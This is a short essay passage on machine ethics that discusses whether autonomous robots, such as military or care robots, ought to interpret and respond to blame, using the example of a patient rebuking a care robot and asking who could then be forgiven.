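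Engineers might give machines a somewhat larger part in these practices. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots should be able to interpret blame and respond to it appropriately, since they will sometimes make mistakes. The same ability could be useful in a care robot. If a patient angrily told the robot that it had no right to keep asking about her treatment, it should change how it behaves toward her and perhaps toward other patients. A nurse might make the same change out of shame. Later patients would benefit either way, but the patient who rebuked the robot would have nobody to forgive unless someone at the hospital accepted the blame.
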